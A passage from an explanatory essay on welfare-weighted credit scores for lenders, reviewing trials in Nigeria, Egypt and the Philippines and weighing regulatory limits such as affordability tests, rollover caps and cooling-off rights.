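The evidence on low scorers is better but still limited. In the original trial, the gain in well-being looked larger for people with low scores and for the unemployed, but these differences were generally not statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. Only 634 people faced the usual credit check, and only the low scorers among them can provide evidence of what happens after a refusal. The researchers measured outcomes after about three months, when borrowers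 still owed much of the money.

Both forests also used only one input, the lender's existing credit score, so two applicants with the same credit score get the same welfare score, even if one needs medicine and the other wants to bet on football. In effect, the method tests whether the lender should approve different ranges of that credit score.

The reported gains are predictions, since the lender never used the new rule. Such predictions tend to be too large. Even if a loan had the same effect on everyone, some groups would appear to gain more by chance. Adding up the predicted gains under a rule that favoured those groups would then show an improvement that did not exist.

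The estimated cost to the lender, as a share of profit, may be too low because the profit measure leaves out the fixed costs of making loans. If a lender collects 1 million naira more than it lends but spends 900,000 on running the business, its actual profit is 100,000 naira. A loss of 1,000 naira is 1 percent of that profit, but only 0.1 percent of the 1 million.

*Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* appeared at a workshop in Kigali in 2023, and no fuller version seems to have followed. Its result suggests that a lender could help some low-scoring applicants cheaply, but the figures of 11 and 61 percent are too uncertain to use in setting policy.

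### Predicting who gains from a loan

Better data might make welfare scores more accurate. In *Big Loans to Small Businesses* (2023), Bryan, Karlan and Osman worked with a large Egyptian lender that randomly offered some business owners loans four times as large as their previous ones and others loans twice as large. The larger loans had little effect on average, but some borrowers gained a lot and others lost a lot.

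The researchers had given the owners psychological and cognitive tests before the loans and used the answers to predict who would benefit. Among the quarter of owners predicted to benefit most, the larger loan raised business profits by 55 percent of the comparison group's average. Among the quarter predicted to benefit least, it lowered them by 52 percent. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly 14 to 96 percent for the gain and 7 to 97 percent for the loss. When the researchers used only the business and demographic data that lenders normally collect, they found no significant differences in who benefited.

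The lender's loan officers would probably have chosen the wrong people for large loans. They thought a large loan would raise the risk of default by nearly 45 percent for the owners who stood to gain most, compared with 25 percent for those who stood to lose most, but there was no evidence that the first group defaulted more. The officers did expect that group to increase its revenues, but they had little reason to act on this, because they lost their whole incentive payment if their repayment rate fell below 97 percent. After the study, the lender began paying them according to the profitability of all their loans.

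These loans were much larger than those most phone lenders make, and business profit is only one part of welfare. The tests would also be easy to game. Owners who did badly with large loans were more likely to agree with statements such as "I tend to act first and worry about consequences later", but an applicant who knew that her answer affected her loan would probably disagree.

*The Potential for Improved Implementation of Microfinance through AI-Driven Targeting* applies the same kind of random forest to several earlier microcredit trials. In trials where many people took up the loans, it calculates that the average gain in household income would be 664 to 1,373 percent larger among the people with the highest predicted gains. These percentages are large partly because the average gains were small. No lender has tested the targeting.

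### Judging what is good for a borrower

A survey of well-being is a proxy too. A lender that wanted a good result could survey borrowers just after paying out the loans, when they have the money but have not yet had to repay it. Someone independent of the lender could reduce this problem by scheduling the survey for after the loans fall due. A borrower might also feel less anxious while becoming poorer, or the reverse, so a single index cannot show whether the loan helped her.

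Applicants could also learn to game the welfare score. In the Nigerian data, predicted gains were highest for people with low credit scores. With a high enough α, applicants could improve their chances of getting a loan by looking less likely to repay, and the lender might select people for their ability to appear desperate.

Borrowers may reasonably resent a lender that scores them on their welfare. When α is above 0.70, the lender refuses to lend to A, even though she wants the loan and would almost certainly repay it, because its model predicts that the loan would leave her 40 shillings worse off. That prediction might be wrong, and A knows things about her life that aren't in the model.

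The Nigerian survey gives this objection some support. Of the respondents, 86 percent called the lender's terms fair and 94 percent did not regret borrowing from it. Researchers have found that inexperienced payday borrowers in the United States underestimate their future borrowing, but new applicants in the Nigerian survey did not. On average, they put their chance of borrowing from the lender in the next 30 days at 62 percent, and only 42 percent did so.

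However, people can be satisfied with a loan before they have finished paying for it. Satisfaction is also weaker evidence when the lender charges hidden late fees, which the lender here does not.

The objection is much weaker when a lender uses a welfare score only to approve more people. For any α between 0.10 and 0.70, the lender in the example approves C and refuses nobody it would otherwise have accepted. If the lender still worries about A, it could show her the full cost or suggest a smaller loan, and let her decide.

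### A social goal that backfired

*Dangers of a Double-Bottom Line* (Karlan, Osman and Zinman, 2018) describes two for-profit banks in the Philippines that tried in 2010 to lend to more poor people without losing profit. The banks added ten questions to their loan application to estimate how likely a household was to be poor. All 27 small business loan officers, at 20 branches, used the new form.

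At ten randomly chosen branches, trainers told officers that the questions would help them find poor applicants and reminded them of the bank's social mission. They also assured officers that poverty did not predict default once the bank accounted for an applicant's other details. At the other ten branches, trainers called the questions "additional household information".

Over the next two years, the officers who heard about the social mission did not bring in significantly more poor applicants. Both groups found very few, averaging about one or fewer per officer. The new applicants at the mission branches were richer, with incomes about 43 percent higher (0.36 log points) and assets about 72 percent higher (0.54 log points). They also seem to have defaulted more often, at a rate 3.4 percentage points above the other group's 12.2 percent. The confidence interval for that difference runs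 from 0.1 to 8.9 points, so it could be very small.

The banks paid officers bonuses for making new loans and keeping repayments on time, but not for finding poor customers. In a survey about four years after the trial began, 75 percent of 68 officers at the two banks said their job was more like working for a bank, and 9 percent said it was more like working for a charity. The officers tended to believe that poorer borrowers were less profitable, though the banks' data did not support this.

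Karlan and colleagues suggest that officers used the poverty questions to screen out people they considered risky. This would explain why the applicants were richer, but the researchers call it speculation. The trial was very small, and the survey came too late to show what officers thought at the time.

An algorithm would apply whatever weight the lender gave to welfare, whereas a loan officer might ignore that goal. But the lender has to set that weight. If it merely adds questions about poverty to a model that predicts repayment, the answers may help it reject poor people more accurately. Managers whose bonuses depend on profit would also have a reason to keep the welfare weight, α, close to zero, or to lower it after a bad quarter.

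### Who would pay for the extra loans

Lenders have little commercial reason to adopt the rule. Approving C costs the lender 22.5 shillings on average, and the 200 shillings of benefit go to her. Repeat business might make up the loss, but then a lender using a score based on long-term profit would approve her anyway.

The research team behind the Nigerian trial hoped that lenders would voluntarily use the new scores alongside ordinary credit scores. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users* describes a positive welfare score as a sign that a customer would both benefit from a loan and be more likely to repay it. Lenders would gain by using the score if benefit and repayment usually went together, but the Nigerian results suggest that they do not, since the clearest benefits were among people with low credit scores.

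A development funder could cover the difference. Paying the lender 22.5 shillings to approve C would bring her 200 shillings of benefit, a much better return than most ways of giving her the money directly. But if the funder paid according to predicted welfare, the lender would have a reason to exaggerate its predictions. The funder would need to check them from time to time by approving some applicants at random and comparing their outcomes with those of the other applicants.

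*Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* also suggests that regulators could ask lenders to disclose their welfare scores. This would work only if the regulator could test the scores in the same way. If using the scores costs about 0.1 percent of profit, lenders would struggle to justify not using them, and the harm to borrowers would look more like neglect than a conflict of interest.

### Limits on lending

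A regulator could instead leave the lender's target alone and restrict the loans it can make.

| Rule | What it could prevent | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability test: the borrower must have enough left after essential spending | Repayment with money for food or rent | Refusal of people with urgent needs |
| Rollover limit: the lender can make only a few loans in a row | Repeated fees on a debt that does not shrink | Lost sales for traders who profit from each loan |
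| Waiting period before payout | Hasty borrowing | Delay in an emergency |
| Right to cancel: the borrower can return the money within a few days without a fee | Loans that people quickly regret | Some unpaid administration for the lender |

None of these rules requires a prediction of welfare, but each can give the wrong result. An affordability test would catch A if she repaid by skipping meals, but not if she had plenty of money and bought something that wasn't worth the fee. C might fail the test because her income is irregular, even though she would gain more than anyone else.

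A test based on loan size alone might have little effect on small loans. In the Nigerian trial, people in the group that faced the usual credit check took out loans worth an average of 9.8 percent of their income in a month. Automatic approval raised this share by 7.9 percentage points for people with low scores. A cap of 30 percent of monthly income would probably have allowed most of these loans, including any that did harm.

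A rollover limit would help the vegetable seller in the earlier example only if it gave her a way out of debt. After three loans in a row from lender A, she owed 2,000 shillings and was paying a fee of 200 a month. If A then had to let her repay in instalments without further fees, the same 200 shillings a month would clear the debt in ten months. If the rule only barred A from lending to her again, she would probably go to lender B and pay 300 a month. The limit would therefore need to cover all her lenders, who would have to share their records.

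The same limit would hurt the successful trader with an identical loan record, who would lose 300 shillings in profit for every month without a loan.

Waiting periods have some experimental support, because the ten-hour delay in Mexico raised repayment. But that study did not measure welfare, and ten hours is a long time for someone who needs medicine. A right to cancel gives borrowers time to reconsider without delaying the money. It would help A only if she noticed her mistake before spending the 1,000 shillings.

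Rolf and colleagues show that some constraints are equivalent to a welfare score. A lender that maximises profit but has to approve similar shares of two groups will make the same decisions as one that adds a welfare bonus for members of the disadvantaged group and a penalty for members of the other. Balancing loans across income bands, as Athey and colleagues proposed, should work in much the same way. The drawback is that everyone in the disadvantaged group gets the bonus, including people whom the loan would harm.

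Affordability tests, rollover limits and cooling-off rules can only stop, delay or undo loans, so none of them would get C her loan. A lender could use a welfare score with a low α, such as 0.15, to approve people like her, and rely on the right to cancel and a limit on rollovers to protect people like A. This would also fit the evidence, which is stronger on the benefits of approving low scorers than on those of refusing safe customers.
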